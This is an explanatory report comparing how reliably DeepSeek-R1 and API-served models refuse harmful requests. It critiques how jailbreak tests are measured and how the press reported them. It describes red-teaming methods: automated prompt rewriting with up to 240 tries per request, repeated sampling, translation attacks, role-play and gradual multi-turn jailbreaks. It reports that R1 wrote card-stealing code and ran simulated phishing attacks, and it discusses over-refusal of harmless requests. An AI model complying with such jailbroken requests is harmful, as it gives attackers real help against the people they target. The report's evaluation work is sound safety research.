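# Refusal robustness of DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight reasoning models compared with API-served models

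## What is being compared, and what counts as a refusal that holds?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. As a reasoning model, it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It is also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters (the weights) and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Developers train most chat models to decline requests for help with crime, violence and similar harms. Refusal robustness is how consistently a model still declines such a request when the wording, framing or language changes.

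In early 2025, several teams reported that R1 complied with most or all of their harmful prompts, while some API-served models refused many of the same prompts. Users can reach an API-served model only through its developer's application programming interface (API), a service through which other software sends requests to the model. The developer can filter and log those requests and the model's responses, and can update the model. How to interpret the early results depends on which copy of R1 the testers used, which safeguards surrounded it, how hard they tried to elicit harmful answers and how they graded the responses.

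### The R1 models

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025, with the website and API already running. The code and weights are under the MIT License, and according to DeepSeek's model card, users may sell products based on R1, modify it and train other models on its outputs. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or word fragment). Some pages list 685 billion parameters; according to SemiAnalysis, the extra 14 billion belong to an auxiliary module included in the download.

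DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a training reward for placing the reasoning between two markers, separate from the final answer. R1's users can read this text, called the reasoning trace. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* pointed out that OpenAI's o1, the API-served reasoning model DeepSeek compared with R1, hides its reasoning steps. Anyone testing R1 for refusals therefore has to grade both the trace and the final answer, because the trace can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal.

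Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs and have 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made them by taking existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and training them further on about 800,000 samples it had curated with R1. Five of the six started from models without an "Instruct" label. The 70-billion-parameter version started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave as an assistant. That model's refusals may come partly from Meta's training, and R1 may not share its failures to refuse, so a result for a distilled model is weak evidence about R1.

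DeepSeek released a revised version, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. Its release note lists better benchmark scores, fewer hallucinations and support for function calling, and links to the new weights, but contains nothing about refusals. DeepSeek also distilled this version into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. "DeepSeek-R1" in a security test could therefore refer to any of several sets of weights.

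### Four routes to the same weights

Even a single version of R1 can be used in four ways. DeepSeek offers it as a chat assistant through its app and website, and to programmers through its API. Third-party hosts run the published weights on their own machines. For example, Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page advertises a version that Microsoft manages on its Azure cloud, and NVIDIA (2025) offered a trial service under its own terms. Users can also download the weights and run a self-hosted copy on hardware they own or rent.

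The routes differ in the safeguards around the model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) divide defences into two kinds. System-level safeguards, usually filters or classifiers, sit outside the model and check or change its inputs and outputs. Model-level safeguards change the model itself, chiefly by training it to recognise and decline harmful requests. Their model-level group also includes system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). For open-weight models, it is more useful to limit the term "model-level" to refusal behaviour trained into the weights, because only that part comes with the download.

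A chat service can refuse even a harmless request at any of three layers. Suppose a user asks how to kill a process, which in computing means stopping a program that has frozen. An input filter with a list of violent words may block the question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the model may give the command or, if its training was clumsy, decline because of the word "kill". An output filter may then withdraw the model's reply. The user sees a refusal in all three cases, but only the model's own refusal comes from its weights. On a self-hosted copy with no added filters, the user gets the model's reply directly.

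DeepSeek's app therefore combines the model's own training with a company filter. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper places that filter in "the official DeepSeek services" without separating the app from the API, so the API may not behave exactly like the app. Each third-party host decides what to add, so a result from one host may not hold at another. A self-hosted copy has whatever filters its operator installs, which may be none. The operator can also alter the weights so that the model no longer refuses, which is called refusal removal, or abliteration when the weights are edited directly.

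The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, with American models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the open weights and ran them without extra filters, to match what a self-hosting user would have. It reached the American models through APIs, with the developers' filters switched on for the safeguard tests. CAISI warned that results from the Chinese developers' own APIs might differ, especially on safeguards. The tests fairly compare what a misuser would face in each case, but they cannot show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably, because the American safeguard results also reflect the filters.

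### Plain requests, simple rewordings and jailbreaks

Testers also differ in how hard they try to get a harmful answer. A plain request states the harmful aim directly, such as asking for a phishing email. A simple rewording changes the request's style, tense or language, or adds a stated purpose such as research, without searching for a version that works. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has built or searched for to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse.

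A rewording becomes a jailbreak when it involves searching for the version of a request that works best. Translating a request once into Zulu is a simple rewording. One of the attacks below translates each request into four languages and keeps the highest-scoring answer, which is a small search, so its success rate belongs with the jailbreaks.

Rates from different levels measure different things. DeepSeek's staff put 1,120 risky questions to several models, then combined questions from the same set with templates from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak instructions. Without DeepSeek's filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the plain questions and 85.9% of the jailbreak versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the testers reached as a complete service, did so for 22.0% and 30.4%. The gap between the two models was about three points on plain questions and more than 55 points under jailbreaks. Comparing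 R1's jailbreak rate with GPT-4o's plain rate would give a gap of about 64 points, which a reader might mistake for a difference in everyday behaviour.

Two jailbreak rates can be just as hard to compare if one attacker had more tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. They cite a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its own attack got 392 responses per request and counted as successful if the best one passed, while the rival got one response. If each independent try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, the chance over 392 tries is about 98%.

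This effect does not require disguising the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, and it refused every one on a single try. They then sent each request, unchanged, 100 times at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models locally. For half of the requests, a language model used as a grader judged at least one of the 100 answers harmful. A model that refuses a request once may therefore answer it after repeated attempts, and a user who hosts the model themselves can keep asking without anyone noticing.

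### HarmBench and the attack success rate

Many tests of R1, including DeepSeek's own, draw on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 "behaviours", each a specific thing a model should not do. Of these, 110 involve images and the other 400 are text. The text behaviours are made up of 200 standard requests that stand alone, 100 requests for copyrighted text, and 100 contextual requests that come with a supporting passage, such as a profile of the person a manipulative email should target.

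By subject the behaviours fall into seven categories:

- cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion
- chemical and biological weapons or drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation and disinformation
- harassment and bullying
- illegal activities
- general harm

A quarter of HarmBench's text behaviours concern copyright, and DeepSeek blamed R1's weak result on requests of this kind, such as one for the lyrics of a well-known song. Reproducing lyrics and explaining how to make a weapon each count as one failure, so a HarmBench total is a poor measure of danger without a breakdown by category.

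Mazeika and colleagues built their test set from the usage policies of four AI companies and removed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. Other test sets are screened less strictly. When Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another jailbreak study, they found questions about using adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of that set without a jailbreak, and some of those answers were not safety failures.

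The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. In HarmBench, this is the share of test prompts that drew out the forbidden behaviour. Many later studies instead report the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. HarmBench also includes a baseline called the direct request, which is a plain request with no attack, so its "attack success rate" may describe responses to plain requests.

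Some of HarmBench's settings suit R1 poorly. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of each response at 512 tokens, after finding that this choice alone could change older measures of success by up to 30%. R1's reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, so a tester who kept the limit would often be grading reasoning without an answer. HarmBench also has the model always pick its most likely next token, but DeepSeek found that this makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves and recommends some randomness. Testers of R1 therefore have to change the standard procedure somewhere, and they may not all change it in the same way.

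### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Most studies then label the thousands of answers with a judge model, a language model instructed to sort them into categories such as safe, unsafe or refused. HarmBench came with its own judge, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and a separate matching test for copyrighted text. DeepSeek found the Llama judge unreliable and switched to GPT-4o.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into four less common languages on three open-weight models. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the attack worked 96.0% of the time. The rate was 2.7% when a judge model also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the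 request back into English. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which supplied the stricter scoring rules, had already found that common grading methods overstate success, partly because prompts that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers less capable.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. HarmBench counts a model as having failed if it clearly tries to comply, even if its code would not run. This is a reasonable measure of willingness to refuse, but someone worried about actual damage would prefer StrongREJECT's approach, which is based on whether the answer would be of any use.

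A judge's errors can also make one model look more harmful than another when the two are equally harmful. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the judge may still report harmful rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. The expected reported rate is the judge's detection rate times the true share of harmful answers, plus its false-alarm rate times the share of harmless ones. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it will report 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% for the second model, it will report 46%. R1's visible trace gives a judge more text, and a different kind of text, than an API-served model that hides its reasoning, so unequal error rates are a real concern in this comparison.

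DeepSeek's judge used three labels, including "safe" for answers that engaged with the question and warned of the risks, and "rejected" for cases where the model or a filter merely declined. DeepSeek preferred "safe" answers to "rejected" ones. A study that records only refusals would count a responsible warning as compliance.

### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every prompt would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but be useless. *XSTest* (2023) named a milder form of this fault "exaggerated safety", in which a model refuses safe requests because they superficially resemble unsafe ones, and traced it to oversensitivity to particular words. The test has 250 harmless prompts, according to *TERM* (2026), and *CourtGuard* (2026) gives killing a process as an example of their sensitive wording. Each type of safe prompt has unsafe counterparts, so a model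 must distinguish the two to do well on both.

Ordinary benchmarks miss over-refusal. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a model with either of two published jailbreak defences refused fewer than 1% of routine science, mathematics and programming questions, but the same defences raised its refusals on XSTest by about 8 and 16 percentage points. A low attack success rate for an API-served model could therefore reflect good judgement about harm or a filter that also blocks harmless requests, such as a request for help with a frozen program. Telling these apart requires counting refusals of harmless requests.

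Three things might explain why some API-served models refused more than R1. DeepSeek may have emphasized refusal less in training, or trained for reasoning in a way that weakened it, so the model itself refuses less often. The API-served models may have had outside filters that a self-hosted copy of R1 lacks. Or the developers may have made different assumptions about who must guard against misuse, with DeepSeek leaving much of that work to whoever deploys the model.

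## What did the security reports of early 2025 test, and what did they find?

The most quoted number about R1's refusals is a 100% attack success rate. Cisco published it in a blog post on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release. The testers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Several other security companies published tests at about the same time. Most of these tests used jailbreaks. One company also gave R1 100 undisguised harmful requests, and R1 gave unsafe answers to at most two.

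### The Cisco test

Cisco's team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each one. The program repeatedly rewrites a request to find a version that the target model will answer. To make the results reproducible, the team set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to 0. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the apparent jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests on R1.

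Cisco also ran the program on five other models and charted the results. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives those for GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-405B.

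| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 48 | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 | 15% to 40% |

ITPro printed 26% for Claude as well, but its breakdown suggests an overall success rate of 36%. It reported success on 87.5% of Claude's cybercrime requests and about 26% of the others. Those rates fit 7 of 8 cybercrime requests and 11 of 42 others, or 18 of 50 in total.

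The last column accounts for chance variation in a sample of only 50 requests. For R1, the lower end is about 93%, the true rate p at which 50 successes in 50 would still happen 2.5% of the time (p^50 = 0.025). The usual formula assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. It fails here because its margin of error is proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size, and this is zero when p̂ is 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small test sets, including Bayesian intervals.

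Only some of the rankings remain well supported after this allowance. Llama resisted the attack on two requests and R1 on none. If the two models were equally vulnerable, both failed attacks would still be on the same model about half the time, so the sample is too small to show which model is more vulnerable. GPT-4o resisted on seven requests. If it and R1 were equally vulnerable, the chance that all seven failed attacks would be on the same model is only about 1%, so R1 probably was easier to jailbreak. Gemini did better than R1 and GPT-4o but worse than Claude and o1-preview. The five-request gap between Claude and o1-preview could easily be chance. Rankings within a category of harm mean very little because a category may have only eight requests.

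In the chart, an open-weight model from Meta did about as badly as R1, and OpenAI's main API-served model did nearly as badly.

### Up to 240 tries per request

Four days after the blog post, the same team released *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which describes what is almost certainly the same attack. The paper reports the same rates as the blog post for Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama and R1, including 100% for R1. For o1-preview, however, it reports 56%, and its main text does not mention the earlier 26%. The higher figure would put o1-preview behind Claude instead of ahead of it. R1 did much worse than o1-preview on either figure, but "100% against 26%" is the larger of the two published gaps.

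The sample came from HarmBench's standard requests, which leave out copyrighted text, so DeepSeek's point about song lyrics cannot explain Cisco's result.

For each request, the program produced up to 240 prompts, and only one had to work. This makes the 100% success rate much less surprising. If R1 had refused 98% of prompts, and each had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 240 tries would be 1 − 0.98^240, or about 99%. The program would then have succeeded on all 50 requests about two times in three. Real attempts are not independent, since the program learns from earlier ones. R1 may well have complied much sooner than in this example, but the published rate can't distinguish between the two cases.

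Sabbaghi and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o succeeded more often when they made more tries. When they sent a single chosen prompt per request, the attack worked on 28% to 42% of requests, depending on which of three variants they used. When they sent all the prompts the same variants had produced, it worked on 78% to 94%.

The researchers ran no other attack on R1, citing limits of time and resources, and Cisco reported no result for the 50 requests in their original wording. The 100% success rate therefore shows that R1 yields to a persistent automated attacker, but does not measure how often it would refuse someone who simply asked.

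On the other five models, the team also tried two older automated attacks, and the order stayed the same, from o1-preview (16% and 20%) up to Llama (92% and 90%). This is some evidence that the chart's ranking did not depend on a single attack program. But rankings can differ between kinds of attack. Cisco later tested 15 API-served models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported attack success rates from 2.2% to 64.9% for the single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for the conversations, with the models in a different order each time.

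### How the press reported it

Cisco wrote that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", meaning that for each of the 50 requests, the program eventually found a rewritten version that R1 answered. Quoted alone, the phrase suggests that R1 answered all 50 requests as originally written.

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* came closest to the truth, describing the work as a jailbreak comparison throughout, but it reported that all of the jailbreak attempts had succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against this misreading, since the success rate usually counts requests, not attempts. R1 may have refused many attempts and still failed on all 50 requests.

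Other outlets left out the rewriting of the prompts or misdescribed it. Dyos (2025), in Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, wrote of 50 common "jailbreak" prompts, as though the team had used a fixed list of well-known tricks. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* called the prompts attacks but also described them as randomly pulled from HarmBench, and its example was a plain request for a script that would persuade a particular person of a conspiracy theory. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, gave R1 a score of zero out of 50. Capacity Media's article correctly explained that the prompts were designed to get around R1's guardrails, but its headline was about failing "all safety tests".

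The news coverage that strayed furthest from its source was BGR's article on another company's report, by the security firm Enkrypt AI. Enkrypt AI's main test of harmful content put its requests inside stories and adjusted them in response to R1's answers, but BGR told readers that they did not even need to try to jailbreak DeepSeek to get harmful content.

The press coverage also contained smaller errors. ITPro said that models follow their guardrails most strictly at temperature 0, perhaps because Cisco had called it "the most conservative setting". That setting reduces randomness but doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which doesn't exist. Few outlets said much about how close that 86% was to R1's result, though CX Today noted that R1 had not done considerably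 worse than Llama and GPT-4o, and some readers made the same point in the comments under Cisco's post.

### The other companies' tests

Holistic AI's *DeepSeek R1 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) is the most useful of the other reports because it gives counts and includes more than one level of test. Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing companies' use of AI, gave R1 and o1 the same 237 prompts: 37 jailbreaks, 100 undisguised harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on similar topics. A judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and people checked the labels.

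R1 gave unsafe answers to 25 of the 37 jailbreaks (68%), and o1 gave none. With so few prompts the 95% intervals are wide, about 50% to 82% for R1 and 0% to 9% for o1, but they are far apart. The 200 prompts that were not jailbreaks accounted for only two of R1's 27 unsafe answers and all five of o1's. Those 200 included 100 plain harmful requests, so R1 answered at most two of these unsafely and o1 at most five, a difference that could easily be chance.

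Holistic AI led with the totals, 11% unsafe responses for R1 and 2% for o1. Those totals depend on the mix of prompts, and doubling the number of jailbreaks would have made R1 look much worse. On plain requests, R1's unsafe rate was at most 2%, far below the 25.2% that DeepSeek found with its own risky questions, so the questions or the grading must differ a great deal. Holistic AI did not report which copy of R1 it used or how many harmless requests were refused, and a needless refusal would presumably have counted as "safe".

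Enkrypt AI, which sells tools for securing AI systems, found in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) that R1 produced harmful content in 45% of the relevant tests. It reported that R1 was 11 times as vulnerable as o1, 6 times as vulnerable as Claude 3 Opus (an older Anthropic model) and 2.5 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o. Those ratios imply rates of about 4% for o1, 7.5% for Claude and 18% for GPT-4o, so the gap is smaller in absolute terms than the report's headline suggests. The tests used jailbreaks, some of them found by step-by-step search. R1 failed 78% of the malicious code tests, but that was only 1.25 times GPT-4o's rate, which implies about 62% for GPT-4o.

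Enkrypt AI's test on chemical, biological and cybersecurity dangers used prompts closer to plain requests. The report describes no disguise for the malicious questions, and R1 gave dangerous information in 13% of cases. This test covered different subjects from the one with the 45% result, so the difference between the two rates cannot measure the effect of jailbreaking. The report also doesn't state how the testers accessed the model or how many prompts they used, and without prompt counts readers cannot calculate confidence intervals for its rates.

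The sample prompts also cast doubt on the results. One asks how mustard gas damages DNA, which is textbook toxicology. Another, offered as an example of malicious code, asks for a program that stays in memory after it finishes, an ordinary technique on old personal computers. A third asks for a blog post on terrorist recruitment, and R1's answer was framed as a guide to countering it. If many of the other prompts were like these, some of the failures recorded for R1 and the other models were not safety failures.

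In *DeepSeek R1 Exposed*, dated 27 January 2025, the threat intelligence company KELA tested R1 with jailbreaks from 2023 that tell a model to play a character without scruples. R1 complied, and in one case wrote a program for stealing card details. KELA's screenshots show the interface of DeepSeek's own chat service, so any filter DeepSeek ran there at the time did not stop these answers.

KELA's comparison with OpenAI is harder to interpret. KELA noted that one of the old jailbreaks no longer worked on GPT-4 and GPT-4o "when phrased in its original form". OpenAI had had two years to train against that text or filter it out, so R1's failure shows that DeepSeek had not done the same. A new jailbreak would be a fairer test of general robustness. KELA also asked, without a jailbreak, for the private contact details and salaries of ten senior OpenAI employees. GPT-4o refused, but R1 produced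 a table of details that KELA concluded were invented. That counts as a failure to refuse, though the answer would have been of little use to anyone. The report gives only examples like these, with no success rates.

Two more companies tested distilled models. One was the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose research team, Unit 42, used one of the largest distilled versions for its examples. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* describes three kinds of jailbreak, mostly conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. The first answers tended to be general, and the testers obtained usable detail by following up. Unit 42 described the bypass rates as high but published no figures. In one example, the model refused a plain request for a phishing email but later wrote one under a jailbreak. The web-hosted version might respond differently, because R1 is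 a different model from the large distilled ones and the web service had a filter around it. Unit 42 nevertheless saw "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently".

Qualys (2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1 with its own product, TotalAI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Fails 58% of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI*, the model failed 58% of the jailbreak tests and 61% of a separate set of direct questions. Information Security Buzz reported that this set had 891 questions in 16 categories, and that the model did worst in "misalignment", which covered unpredictable behaviour as well as harmful answers. The 61% is therefore not a rate of failed refusals, which probably explains why the model did worse on the direct questions than on the jailbreaks. Neither figure describes the 671-billion-parameter R1.

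### Did cheap training weaken R1?

To explain its result, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", and named reinforcement learning (training by reward), the model's checking of its own reasoning, and distillation. The test gives almost no support for this. Cisco compared finished models from different companies, which differ in size, data, safety training and surrounding filters, and did not vary any training method while holding the rest fixed. ITPro reported that no direct evidence linked DeepSeek's training techniques to the result.

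Cisco's own chart also doesn't fit the idea well. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model too, and it had the lowest attack success rate of the six models in the blog post. Attacks on Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, succeeded nearly as often as attacks on R1. Distillation is an especially weak explanation, because it could affect the smaller distilled models that Unit 42 and Qualys tested but not R1 itself.

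A simpler possibility is that DeepSeek put less work into teaching R1 to withstand attacks, whatever the rest of its training cost. Cisco's researchers later moved towards a similar view. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with multi-turn attacks. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reported success rates from about 26% to 93%. The researchers attributed much of that spread to "alignment strategies and lab priorities", meaning how each developer trained its model to behave and what it cared about most. This explanation again rests on comparing different companies' products. To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of a lack of safety work, researchers would have to attack the same model before and after each stage of training.

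### The companies' commercial interest

All of these companies sell products that their findings help advertise. Cisco recommended third-party guardrails and said its method resembled the one in its AI Defense product. Enkrypt AI also recommended guardrails, KELA offered a free trial of its testing platform, and Qualys named its product in the title of its report.

A company that sells protection benefits from testing the attacks most likely to work, from headlines such as "11x", and from presenting a weakness that many models share as if it were particular to one. This is a good reason to be wary of how these companies chose and presented their results. Several of the reports also left out the number of prompts or the refusals along the way, which the companies had no commercial reason to publish.

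The testers' commercial interest in finding weaknesses is a poor reason to doubt that the jailbreaks worked. DeepSeek had the opposite interest, and its own tests also found R1 easy to jailbreak without the company's filter. Sabbaghi and colleagues released the code for their attack, and anyone with enough hardware can run it against the public weights. Holistic AI published counts showing that R1 did about as well as o1 on requests without a jailbreak, although this result did little to help the company's sales. KELA's and Unit 42's reports deserve less weight in a comparison because they consist of successful examples. Those examples prove that R1 or a distilled copy could be jailbroken, but Cisco's program also jailbroke GPT-4o on 43 of 50 requests.

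## How often did DeepSeek-R1 comply with plain requests and simple rewordings?

Cisco's 100% attack success rate came from a program that could send up to 240 versions of each request. A person who asks once, plainly or in slang or another language, may get a different answer. In 2025, university teams, Chinese companies and DeepSeek itself ran tests closer to that situation. R1 typically gave unsafe answers to between a quarter and a third of plain requests on a mix of subjects. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

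### ASTRAL's 1,260 reworded requests

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, began testing R1 eight days after its release. Their program, ASTRAL, has a language model write harmful requests that cover every combination of three features:

- 14 subjects, such as theft, terrorism and self-harm
- six writing styles: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions
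- five kinds of persuasion, such as citing an expert or appealing to logic

There are three requests for each combination, or 14 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 1,260 in total. The model that wrote them in November 2024 could browse the news, so many of them mention that month's US election.

The "DeepSeek-R1" in the title is the 70-billion-parameter distilled model, which the team used because the full R1 would not run on its hardware. It gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%). OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that the team tested as an unreleased beta through an early-access programme, gave 15 (1.2%).

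This tenfold gap is between a model on its own and a complete service. OpenAI's API rejected 565 of the requests as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the team counted those rejections as safe. O3-mini answered 2.2% of the remaining 695 requests unsafely, and it is unknown how it would have answered the rejected ones. The team had earlier run the same requests on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when OpenAI's API did not block requests in this way, so those results are a closer comparison. The automatic judge flagged 161 answers from the distilled R1, about twice as many as the 79 from GPT-4o, and 59 from GPT-4.

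GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged the answers, and the researchers then read every one it had marked unsafe or uncertain. They agreed with it on 148 of the 161 answers from R1, but on only 13 of the 20 from o3-mini. They did not read the answers marked safe, so both models' true rates of unsafe answers could be higher. Some of the researchers' decisions are also debatable. For example, one answer they list as unsafe describes how technology companies have allegedly tracked children online without their parents' consent, a subject of ordinary news reporting.

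The style of a request mattered much more than the five kinds of persuasion, which made almost no difference. Slang and dialect accounted for a third of the requests but only 8% of the distilled R1's unsafe answers, which implies an unsafe rate of about 3% for those two styles and 17% for the other four. Technical terms and role-play produced the most unsafe answers. But ASTRAL doesn't include a plain version of each request, so it's unclear whether technical language made the model more compliant than usual or slang made it less so.

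### Regulations, cyberattacks and phishing

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the full R1, its 70-billion-parameter distilled version and o3-mini. They also tested Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models that do not reason at length. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the results are safety rates, so higher numbers are better.

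| Test | R1 | R1 70B (distilled) | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 51.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 52.9% | 70.1% |
| Cyberattack requests | 7.4% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 27.1% | 80.9% |
| Running malicious code | 49.6% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 95% |

The broadest of these tests is *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), whose 5,694 prompts cover 314 risk categories taken from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. The test mixes plain requests with simple rewordings. Some prompts are in exaggerated dialect, such as one in mock Scots about getting reworded articles past plagiarism checkers.

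R1's 51.6% is less alarming than it sounds because AIR-Bench covers many requests that models commonly answer. Models refused least often in categories such as political persuasion and advice in regulated industries. Even Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of the prompts in 11 categories that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable. On AIR-Bench, R1 did worse than o3-mini, about as well as Llama 3.3, and better than V3.

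The cyberattack test draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking computer systems. Zhou and colleagues made one request for help with each of 377 techniques and counted an answer as safe only if it contained nothing useful to the attacker. R1 answered about 28 of the requests safely, and o3-mini about 305. All the open-weight models answered fewer than a third safely, and R1 did worst. The code test has 500 tasks that invite a model to run malicious code or break out of a restricted environment. R1 did far worse on these than both V3 and o3-mini.

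In the phishing test, the tested model plays an attacker who tries to get personal information from a victim or persuade the victim to run malicious software. Another language model plays the victim, with a profile that includes a job and interests. A conversation counts as safe only if the tested model never attacks. R1 and V3 attacked in all 200 conversations and Llama 3.3 in 96% of them. o3-mini was the exception, attacking in only 10 of the 200. An automatic grader rated R1's attempts as more skilled than those of the other two open-weight models, with an average of 2.89 out of 5, against 2.17 for V3 and 1.61 for Llama.

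These results also show that ASTRAL's 12% is a poor estimate for R1. The distilled model was a little less safe than R1 on AIR-Bench but considerably safer on cyberattacks, so its results don't consistently overstate or understate R1's safety.

O3-mini had higher safety rates than R1 and refused only slightly more harmless requests. On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, R1 fully answered 96.0% and o3-mini 92.8%, a difference of eight prompts. R1 wrongly refused to say why purple carrots should not get US visas and instead gave a statement about China's commitment to equality. But XSTest contains few questions like those a security professional would ask, and o3-mini might refuse more of those.

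A later retest found a smaller gap between R1 and another API-served model, GPT-4o. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Naphade and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 prompts on R1 and 13 other models, with the newer GPT-5.4-mini as judge. A refusal scored one point, a partial or evasive answer half a point, and full compliance zero. R1 averaged 0.59 and GPT-4o 0.58.

The team also had language models write new prompts meant to sound more like real users, half of which begin with an appeal to authority. On the English prompts, R1's average fell to 0.45, while GPT-4o's barely changed, at 0.56. It is unclear how much of R1's larger drop was due to the appeals to authority, because the new set also covers 21 additional risks and the published averages combine prompts with and without the appeal.

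The subject of a request affected scores more than either change did. Across the new prompts, R1 averaged 0.05 on advice in heavily regulated industries, 0.47 on weapons and 1.00 on sowing division between social groups. GPT-4o scored 0.10, 0.69 and 1.00 in the same categories.

### HarmBench without a jailbreak

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives a result for plain requests, which Cisco's test did not. It covers 200 HarmBench requests in six categories, none of them about copyright. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify harmful text, judged 30.0% of R1's answers harmful. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

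| Category | R1 harmful | Requests | V3 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 58.8% | 20 of 34 | 50.0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons or drugs | 46.4% | 13 of 28 | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 42.5% | 17 of 40 | 35.0% |
| Illegal activities | 12.1% | 7 of 58 | 3.4% |
| General harm | 9.5% | 2 of 21 | 4.8% |
| Harassment | 5.3% | 1 of 19 | 5.3% |
| All | 30.0% | 60 of 200 | 18.0% |

Three categories account for 50 of the 60 failures. The most worrying difference is in chemical and biological requests, where R1 failed on 13 of 28 and V3 on one. Even with so few requests, that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

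Google's small open-weight model Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to only 0.5% of the same 200 requests when they were asked plainly. When the researchers used R1 to write a disguised version of each request, Gemma's rate rose to 73.0% and R1's to 72.5%. The jailbreak results alone would therefore hide the large difference between the two models on plain requests.

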